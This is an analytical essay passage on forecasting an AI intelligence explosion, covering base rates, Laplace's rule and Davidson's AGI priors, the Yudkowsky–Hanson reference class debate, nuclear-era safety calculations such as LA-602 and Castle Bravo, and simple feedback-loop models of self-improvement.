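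The 7,000-year jump in explosive power does not directly support Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and the first nuclear reactor. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison is about how quickly a single pile of uranium goes from inert to extremely reactive. The jump in explosive power seems to have come mainly from nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones.

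On average, each trend in the survey had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year. Taken at face value, this rate gives any particular measure of AI progress about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade. The chance for a typical technology is probably lower, since the researchers went looking for jumps. But people measure AI in many ways, and a jump in at least one measure is more likely than a jump in any particular one. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress.

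For self-improving AI, a lasting change in the rate of progress would matter more than a single jump, but the survey was not designed to find such changes. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump at that point was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. Grace did notice that in 14 of the 15 trends where progress changed pace sharply, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a sudden jump in what AI can do would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

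### Forecasting something that has never happened

We can estimate how often jumps happen by counting past ones. When something has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, but zero is a bad forecast because everything that has ever happened had a first time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the opposite case, in which something has happened every time so far. He asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day until now.

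We can apply Laplace's answer to an invention by treating each year of work on it as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *q*. Laplace represented complete ignorance of *q* by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *q*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of *q* gives 1/(*n* + 1). Likewise, the probability of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).

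Suppose *n* trials have already failed. To find the probability that the next *m* will fail too, divide the probability of *n* + *m* failures by the probability of *n* failures, which gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success in those *m* trials is therefore

1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For the very next trial, *m* is 1 and the chance comes to 1/(*n* + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. His study, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, covers when AGI will arrive but not what happens next. Researchers usually date the start of the field to 1956. If we count the 70 years since then as failures, the rule gives a 1/72 (1.4%) chance of success in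 the next year and a 12.3% chance in the next ten.

The rule considers only the number of years without success, so it would give the same 12.3% for a perpetual motion machine if people had spent 70 years trying to build one. Davidson's main objection is that the rule starts out far too optimistic. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%. The length of a trial matters less as failures accumulate. After 70 years, monthly trials give 12.5% for the next decade, almost the same as yearly ones, but the excessive initial optimism still inflates both estimates.

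Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible starting point. Laplace's rule works as though we had already seen two imaginary trials, one a success and one a failure. Davidson keeps the imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. If the chance of success on the first trial is *p*, then after *n* real failures the chance on the next trial is

1/(1/*p* + *n*).

With *p* = 1/300, there are 299 imaginary failures and one imaginary success. Seventy real failures reduce the chance of success on the next trial from 1/300 to 1/370, or 0.27%, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. After *n* real failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1). He calls the result "semi-informative" because *p* reflects some information about how hard such projects usually are, but not how close AI researchers have come.

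The table uses this formula to show the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, assuming nobody has built it before then. The top row is Laplace's rule. Davidson considered 1650 as a start date because philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols around that time, and 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable then.

| Chance on the first trial | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
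|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.6% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date makes a tenfold difference under Laplace's rule but hardly matters when *p* is 1/1000, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. With a very early start date, a year of ancient history also counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by measures such as economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials instead of almost 7,000.

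A trial can also be a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, which makes more sense than a calendar year if research effort drives progress. Another option is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system so far. Both totals were growing quickly in 2021, so more trials would fit into the years ahead. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' years and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall estimate was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

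The value of *p* usually matters most, and Davidson estimated it from reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he suggested a 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to a *p* of 1/300. The rate at which famous mathematical conjectures are solved suggests about 1/170. For technologies that transform work and society, he assumed that there had been only two and concluded that *p* should be below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak. They also reintroduce the difficulty that Laplace's rule seemed to avoid, because a forecaster with no past successes to count has to use those of other technologies.

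One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* thought the approach useless because there is no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. Davidson doesn't claim that research is literally a series of identical trials, but he argues that his choice of inputs affects the results far more than the trial model does. When he tried a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, its results were within a factor of two of his original model's after a few decades.

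The approach also leaves out how capable AI has become. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of AI research, so the same omission was more likely to make the estimates too low.

### Which past cases count

An insurer estimating the chance that a 60-year-old cyclist who smokes will die within ten years could use the death rate for 60-year-olds, for cyclists or for smokers. The cyclist belongs to all three groups, and their death rates differ. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. They usually see it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that other accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the account that treats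 probabilities as degrees of belief. Davidson, whose report Hájek reviewed, presents his figures as reasonable degrees of belief, and they also change with the class he uses.

Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions and can check which way of grouping customers works best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. A forecaster of self-improving AI has only one case and can't check any classification against the outcome until the forecast is no longer needed.

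Yudkowsky calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the number of possible classes is unlimited and everyone has a different favourite. One acquaintance compared AI to evolution and expected nature to remain brutal. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it to everything that has improved at the rate of Moore's law, and expected this to continue to humanity's benefit. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's "one true analogy" was the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky found it easier to disagree productively with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because they would propose a specific design and discuss how it would work.

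Hanson replied that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. Yudkowsky was predicting a sudden, large and lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity. Hanson counts three earlier events of that kind, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, and thinks they provide "a useful if weak data-driven prior". Many dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the growth rate has jumped only three times. He accepts that AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but he considers it unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless there is some reason to think it unusually powerful.

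Yudkowsky instead groups self-improving AI with changes to the basic structure of whatever does the designing. His main earlier examples are the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans. The choice of class greatly changes the estimate from Laplace's rule, whose general form gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. If Hanson's "many dozens" of factors means sixty, three successes give the next factor a 6.5% chance of causing a jump. Yudkowsky's class has two successes in two trials, which gives 75%. Neither man did this calculation, and neither class is good enough to support it. Hanson has no list of the factors that failed to change the growth rate, and he counts minor factors the same as major ones. Yudkowsky's two examples are well known because their effects were enormous, so his class may leave out structural changes that had little effect.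 AI Impacts introduced the same bias by asking people to suggest jumps, though its sample was larger.

Hanson responds to the charge of "reference class tennis" by arguing that some classes deserve more trust than others. Economists have spent decades working out which features of an economy help to explain its growth, and have tested their categories on many real cases. He would use those categories to judge how similar self-improving AI is to earlier events, and would distrust categories invented for the purpose. This approach helps more with forecasting AI's effect on the whole economy than with forecasting what happens inside a single AI project, since Hanson himself says that his preferred literature is about large economies.

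Hanson also said that old categories should shape how we think about self-improving AI only "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". People could disagree about whether a doubling in the pace of one company's progress, due mostly but not entirely to AI, counts as substantial. If it does, then by Hanson's standard forecasters should now revise their categories using what they observe at AI companies.

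## Calculating a new event from known parts

Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because a coasting rocket obeys laws that astronomers had tested on planets and comets for centuries. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong inside view" for this kind of forecast, where the event is new but its parts are well understood.

Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear bombs, made two well-known forecasts this way. They calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the Earth's atmosphere, and so far no explosion has done so. They also calculated the power of a new kind of hydrogen bomb, but it was far more powerful than they expected.

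### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Air is mostly nitrogen. If an explosion heated it enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy. That energy would heat the surrounding air until its nuclei fused too, and the fire might spread around the planet. Nobody could estimate this risk from past cases, because nobody would have survived one. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, a year after the first nuclear explosions.

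They reduced the problem to a comparison. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses.

To estimate the energy produced, the three physicists needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react. Nobody had measured this, so they assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch. Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a target area, called a cross section, and this assumption gave an area of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The cross sections already measured for nitrogen reacting with neutrons and alpha particles peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. The three physicists also assumed that each reaction between nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy heated the air nearby.

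The main energy loss is radiation from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Physicists already had formulas for this process, which let the team calculate the loss at any temperature.

The losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and a fire could spread only if this ratio fell below 1. It shrank as the temperature rose, to roughly 2 near 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than a thousand cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. The heated region would also be so wide that the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out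 and carry off even more energy.

The physicists didn't need the missing measurement because they needed only an upper limit on the energy produced. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, and they deliberately left out several effects that might have made ignition harder. They also considered other sources of energy, including oxygen, the hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean, and the particles that each reaction releases, and concluded that none would change the result.

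Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They wrote "likely" because they thought there was a remote chance that the air could keep burning by a more complicated process than the one they had modelled. They also warned that a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

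A ceiling is much less useful to someone designing a fusion bomb, who needs the actual reaction rates. The main fuels are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts how physicists measured the reaction between them. Konopinski suggested using tritium in 1942, probably because of a brief remark in a 1938 paper. A Purdue University team measured the reaction the following year and found it so likely that Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear theorist, refused for a time to believe the result. At Los Alamos in 1945–46, experimenters saw so many pulses on their screen that they thought the equipment was breaking down. At the energies that matter for fusion, deuterium was about a hundred times as likely to react with tritium as with more deuterium, because the combined nucleus happened to have an excited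 state at almost exactly the right energy. Chadwick and colleagues say nobody could have predicted this before the measurements.

### What the designers of Castle Bravo left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear explosion. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the fallout exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation.

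The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. The rest was mostly lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. But according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the very fast neutrons from deuterium–tritium fusion split lithium-7 into helium and more tritium. The extra tritium fused with deuterium and released more fast neutrons. Ord and colleagues attribute most of the explosion's energy to lithium-7.

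By 1952 Los Alamos had measured the reaction between deuterium and tritium to within a few per cent, but that precision could not make up for a source of tritium missing from the calculations. The designers knew that their calculations needed testing. Kunkle and Ristvet describe the device as an experiment to gather basic design data, and the test had more instruments than any other in the series.

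Both forecasts used sound nuclear physics, but as far as anyone knows, only LA-602 included every reaction that mattered. A range such as 4 to 8 megatons can reflect uncertainty about the reactions in a model, but not the effect of one that the modellers have dismissed. LA-602 was also less vulnerable to omissions. An omission could overturn its conclusion only if the missing factor added a lot of energy or prevented much of the energy loss, whereas the Bravo team was predicting an exact yield, which any sizeable omission would change.

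Sometimes a forecaster cannot complete the list. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its temperature and how fast it conducts heat. He got 20 to 40 million years; the modern figure is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues point out that he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Kelvin could not have known to account for this heat, whereas Bravo's designers could have measured how fast neutrons affect lithium-7.

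### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues propose a correction for such mistakes. They start from the observation that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the event, such as a catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the event *X* calculated from the argument, assuming the argument has no flaws. P(not *A*) is the probability that the argument has a flaw, and P(*X* | not *A*) is the probability of the event if it does.

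Suppose you estimate the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion, based on an argument that looks solid. You give the argument only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and you think the risk would be 1% if it were. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1% of one in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand. The total is therefore about one in a hundred thousand, which is 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

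If a report concludes that something is impossible, P(*X* | *A*) is zero and the whole risk comes from the second term of the sum. LA-602 comes close to this, since it argues that no bomb could ignite the air if its assumptions are right. It also raises a concern about the complexity of the argument, which is in effect a concern about P(not *A*).

An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues class Kelvin's error as a failure of theory, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, and Bravo's as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the physics but used too narrow a model. Calculations can fail even on the problems we know best how to solve. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

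The correction matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an example from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written an analysis of the danger, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The overall risk could be that small only if the chance of a mistake that hid a real danger were also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody's reasoning is that reliable.

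### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The last two numbers in the worked example are guesses, but we can compare the one in a thousand with some evidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. But these figures come from a database of medical research, and physicists may make fewer mistakes.

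A forecaster can also count the steps in an argument. Ord and colleagues do this for a 1999 paper on whether a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, could produce a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. The paper put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When the researchers corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to below one in a trillion a year, so finding a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

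The risk we would face if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this figure should be for the Large Hadron Collider. The table shows how much the overall estimate depends on it when the original argument puts the risk at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk, roughly |
|---|---|---|
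| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000,000 |

The objection is right that none of these totals is a measurement. But leaving out the correction is also a guess, because it assumes that the argument can't be wrong or that a mistake would leave no extra risk. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the total stays near one in a billion only if the risk given a flaw is no more than about one in a million, and that claim needs a separate argument. So the formula can show that an estimate is too confident, but it doesn't give us a reliable replacement.

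*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to defend rough estimates on practical grounds. The engineers who warned against the 1986 launch had no large trials to draw on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people who have to decide must work with experts' imprecise and contested probabilities. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

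Another worry is that the correction could justify forbidding anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible way for the pencil to do this, *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works only if we can tell which mechanisms are plausible, and before 1954 the designers of Bravo would probably not have included lithium-7 among them.

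The better remedy is to add an independent argument that would still hold if the first one failed. Mangano's analysis, written with Steven Giddings, has three such arguments, and all of them would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. The first is that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, they would still be as harmless as those made by cosmic rays unless black holes could quickly lose their electric charge, and known physics suggests that black holes that didn't evaporate couldn't do so. If that was wrong too, similar black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars, and astronomers can see that they haven't.

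### The missing laws of AI research

A calculation like LA-602 for self-improving AI would compare how much a given improvement in AI increases the research that AI can do with how much more research the next improvement requires. Progress would keep speeding up as long as the first quantity exceeded the second, just as a fire in the air would keep spreading as long as it produced more energy than it lost.

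Forecasters would need measured laws linking research effort to capability, and they don't have them. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic describes one company over one period. LA-602 depended on knowing how gains and losses changed as the air became hotter. Similarly, a forecaster needs to know how the effect of AI on research will change as AI becomes more capable than any system yet measured. Economists have tried to estimate such relationships from past research, but people did most of that research.

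It is also hard to set an upper limit on how much a doubling of research effort could improve AI. The physicists could use the size of a nitrogen nucleus to set a sensible limit on how often nuclei would react, even though nobody had measured the reaction. AI forecasters have no comparable limit, or even an agreed unit of capability, so anyone who says one system is twice as capable as another has to say on which test.

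The list of causes may also be incomplete. Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, but the company's speed-up was twofold. A model that included the productivity gain but left out the wait for experiments could have overestimated the speed-up by a factor of six. Other omissions could lead to an underestimate, as with Bravo.

With so much unknown, the correction for flawed arguments matters for more than tiny probabilities. Suppose an argument gives a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the chance is 20%. The total is 6.7%, and 6 percentage points of that come from the case in which the argument is flawed. Until someone measures the laws, a causal forecaster can still reason about which effects speed up or slow down progress, as Yudkowsky did, but can't calculate which will be stronger.

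## Reasoning about a new feedback loop

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Ray Kurzweil in 2001 about a chart of how much computing power $1,000 would buy in future years. The curve followed Moore's law past the power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked whether the trend would continue unchanged once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as ours. Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep it going. He seemed to think that chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became better at improving them, which would leave the dates on his chart unchanged.

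Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since. But nobody had measured how quickly chips become harder to improve, so both men had to reason about a cause whose size they didn't know.

### Trends whose causes have changed

Yudkowsky argues that forecasters shouldn't extend a pattern past a change in the causes that produced it unless they describe those causes and work out what the change does. He therefore objects to extending Moore's law past the arrival of superintelligent machines. In his account, the number of transistors on a chip is on one level and the engineers who put them there are on the level below, and he distrusts extending any curve on the upper level past a change in the lower one.

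In Yudkowsky's picture, each generation of chips needs more knowledge and better manufacturing than the last, and Moore's law describes how fast human engineers have met these demands. Faster engineers should meet them sooner. He starts with a version of Moore's law in which computing speed doubles every 18 months, then supposes that the researchers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously instead of after each doubling, the same assumptions would give 26 months.

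Yudkowsky doesn't believe this estimate, but it fits the historical record exactly as well as Kurzweil's chart does. The chart assumes that progress depends on calendar time, while the estimate assumes that it depends on how much thinking the researchers have done. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so we can't use the record to determine which assumption is right.

He then returns to minds running a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death. He asks whether anyone still thinks they would need 18 months to design and build their next generation of chips.

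Researchers who thought a million times faster would probably need less than 18 months, but the time saved depends on how much of it is spent thinking. Suppose thinking takes half the time, and building and testing take the rest. Thinking a million times faster then cuts the total to about nine months. If thinking takes only a tenth, the total falls to about 16 months. Progress speeds up in both cases, which is why Yudkowsky is so confident of the direction, but the speedup could be anything from about 11%, if thinking takes a tenth of the time, to a millionfold, if it takes all of it.

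His assumption that the engineers stayed the same is also only partly true. Their brains stayed the same, but their tools improved enormously, and Yudkowsky notes that nobody could now design a chip with two billion transistors without a computer's help. Moore's law therefore already includes some feedback from better computers to chip design, and it stayed roughly exponential anyway. This makes it harder to say how large a change in the causes has to be before the old curve stops being useful, though it gives no reason to expect the curve to survive the replacement of the engineers themselves.

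Yudkowsky also imagines a sceptic who objects that "difficulty" and "knowledge" have no units and that other invented curves might give quite different answers, whereas transistor counts are solid observations. He concedes that relying on curves that are hard to observe leaves plenty of room for error, but he denies that this makes the measured curve a safe choice.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem in the 1970s. They had noticed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low, a relationship called the Phillips curve. It seemed to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. As Yudkowsky tells the story, economists had observed the curve while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation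 and planned for it. The curve shifted, and the country had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship depending on people's expectations, such as the Phillips curve, cannot predict the effects of a policy that changes those expectations. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Lucas wanted economists to start from things that a new policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out how people would respond.

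Like the Phillips curve, Moore's law is a real, well-measured regularity that depends on something a forecaster might overlook. But Lucas's remedy is harder to apply to self-improving AI. Economists can study how firms and workers make decisions, and they have many policy changes to learn from. The things most likely to stay the same when AI takes over research are how hard the remaining problems are and how much thinking each requires, and nobody knows how to measure either.

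Yudkowsky sees his disagreement with Hanson as a conflict between the outside view and the Lucas critique. Forecasters who take the outside view prefer quantities with a long record, such as world output. The Lucas critique implies that they should prefer quantities that will behave the same way after the change. Forecasters would like a quantity that meets both conditions, but one with a long record is often the combined result of many causes, any of which might change.

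Hanson denied that he was only extending curves. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he said he had tried to interpret the historical pattern in terms of deeper causes, and that Yudkowsky kept dismissing this as surface similarity. According to another comment there, anyone can criticise an outside view by claiming a deeper analysis, but social scientists find that most such analyses do worse because the method is so open to bias. That bias is a real danger for Yudkowsky, since someone free to choose which unmeasured causes to consider can reach almost any conclusion.

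### The recursion argument

When a capable AI writes a chess program, the AI itself doesn't change. But if it designs a better way of storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses, it can install the new method in itself and do better at its next task. Yudkowsky thinks nothing in human history is quite like this. People have invented farming and science, which helped them invent other things, but they have never redesigned their own brains.

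He illustrates the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you will have received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, you earn interest on that too, and your wealth grows exponentially. In the first case, the total *y* depends only on the time *t*:

y = f(t)

In the second, the rate at which *y* grows depends on how large *y* already is:

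dy/dt = f(y)

Yudkowsky says that self-improvement replaces the first kind of equation with the second, so we shouldn't expect the future to continue past trends. How fast it departs from them depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and he looks in the history of the brain for evidence of how quickly that difficulty grows.

Natural selection improved brains by much the same process for hundreds of millions of years, without insight and without redesigning itself. If better brains had become drastically harder to find, progress should have slowed sharply. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Nor did human intelligence require a brain a hundred times larger. Our brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and our prefrontal cortex is about six times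 as large. Yudkowsky concludes that a constant process of selection produced steady or slightly accelerating progress, at least up to the human level. Human brains then stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years, while knowledge and technology grew exponentially or faster. He asks what will happen when that knowledge is used to improve brains.

Yudkowsky does not think every such loop explodes. A compiler that can speed itself up only once stops improving almost immediately. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, got a little further. It contained rules of thumb for solving problems and others for improving the rules, and it could apply the second kind to themselves. Some of the rules worked noticeably better as a result and made a few further improvements, but then progress stalled. Yudkowsky thinks people had supplied nearly all the intelligence in these programs,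 which were too weak to get much further alone.

He concludes from all this that a self-improving AI should either stop improving or improve explosively. It would improve at a pace people find comfortable only if improvements became harder at exactly the right rate, a possibility he calls the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

The evidence from brains is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky himself says selection for intelligence may have intensified in our recent ancestors, in which case the search was not constant. In his 2013 paper he also says *Homo erectus* may be a misleading milestone, because biologists name species for being distinct and not for reaching a particular level of intelligence. The history of brains also shows only how hard it was for natural selection to improve them. An engineer with insight might find all the easy improvements early and then struggle. Yudkowsky mentions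 a version of this objection as a small loophole, but doubts that improvements would become much harder just as AI took over the work.

### Whether a loop must stall or explode

We can test the conclusion with a simple family of equations:

dy/dt = y^a

Here *y* stands for the AI's capability, and *a* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1%. If *a* is 0, improvements don't speed up later ones, as with the bond whose owner spends the interest. Starting from *y* = 1, the solution for any *a* other than 1 is

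y = (1 + (1 − a)t)^(1/(1 − a)).

When *a* is 1, the solution is the exponential curve e^t. The table shows how long each of the first three doublings takes, and how far capability has risen by *t* = 10. The unit of time could be a month or a decade.

| *a* | Solution | First doubling | Second | Third | *y* at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 36 |
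| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | (1 − t/2)⁻² | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | infinite from *t* = 2 |

With *a* = 0.5, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. By *t* = 100, capability is about 2,600 times its starting level. Progress wouldn't stop even if *a* were negative. It would stop only if the AI ran out of improvements it could make, as the compiler and EURISKO did, and a forecaster would need a separate reason to expect that.

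Yudkowsky is right that steady exponential growth requires *a* to be exactly 1. If *a* is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and after twenty doublings they take four times as long as at the start. If *a* is 1.1, they take about a quarter as long. Doublings slow down for every value between 0 and 1, but that is very different from growth stopping. To predict an explosion, Yudkowsky needs the further premise that *a* is above 1 and stays there long enough to matter.

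His historical evidence can support this premise. Suppose that with unchanging brains, knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge people already have, so that *a* is 1. If knowledge also improves the brains, even slightly, each increase in knowledge speeds up progress in two ways, which pushes *a* above 1. The argument works without an estimate of how much the brains improve, but it depends on *a* having been about 1 already, and Yudkowsky expressed doubts about that in a postscript to the same post. He was sure that physical production had grown exponentially, because people reinvest what they produce, but much less sure about knowledge. He questioned whether humanity had really learned as much since 1938 as in all of earlier history.

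The number of researchers was also rising. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more money and researchers' time into successive generations of chips, and that a cynic might say exponentially growing investment in science yields roughly constant yearly progress. He agrees with the cynics, though he suspects that the social organisation of science wastes much of the extra effort. A less cynical explanation is that later discoveries are harder. If so, a fixed number of researchers would have slowed down over time, and *a* may have been below 1 before AI joined the loop. Closing the loop would raise *a*, but perhaps not above 1. Economists have since tried to estimate this exponent.

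Even if we knew that *a* was above 1, we would know little about when an explosion would happen. If capability starts out growing by 2% a year and *a* is 1.1, the equation reaches infinity in 500 years. If capability starts out growing by 100% a year, the equation reaches infinity in ten. In either case, physical limits would intervene before then.

How fast a feedback loop grows also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor took as long as two minutes to double its output only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of split atoms. Yudkowsky points out that the output would have doubled every tenth of a second if the immediate neutrons alone had given *k* = 1.0006. Similarly, an AI that improves by rewriting its own software might complete many rounds in the time an AI that needs new chip factories completes one.

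The value of *a* also need not stay constant. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* divides the work of improving AI into categories, each with its own S-shaped curve. At first, AI is too weak to help much with a category. In the middle of the curve, each unit of intelligence it puts in produces more than one unit of improvement. Later, the remaining improvements become very hard to find. Capability could therefore rise in bursts. A burst would lead directly into another only if it left the AI good enough to start on the next category.

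Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is transforming research and engineering jobs but argues that self-improvement is too lossy to cause a sudden takeoff. Whether losses prevent an explosion depends on how they grow. If a fixed share of every gain is lost, *a* stays the same, so a loop that would have exploded still does, but later. If the share lost grows, *a* would fall, which could turn an explosion into steady but slowing progress.

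By 2013 Yudkowsky himself was describing a middle case, an "intelligence combustion", between an "intelligence fizzle" and an "intelligence explosion". In a combustion, AI gradually does more of the world's thinking and the economy's growth rate gradually rises. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson and said the three cases were points on a spectrum.

### Earlier loops and gradual takeoff

Hanson replied to the recursion argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, saying that feedback of this general kind isn't new. Growth through one channel had sometimes opened further channels, which enabled more growth. Farming, for example, supported larger populations, and more people meant more inventors. He thought the real question was how closely those cases resembled an AI that gets smarter and can then change its own design in more and better ways.

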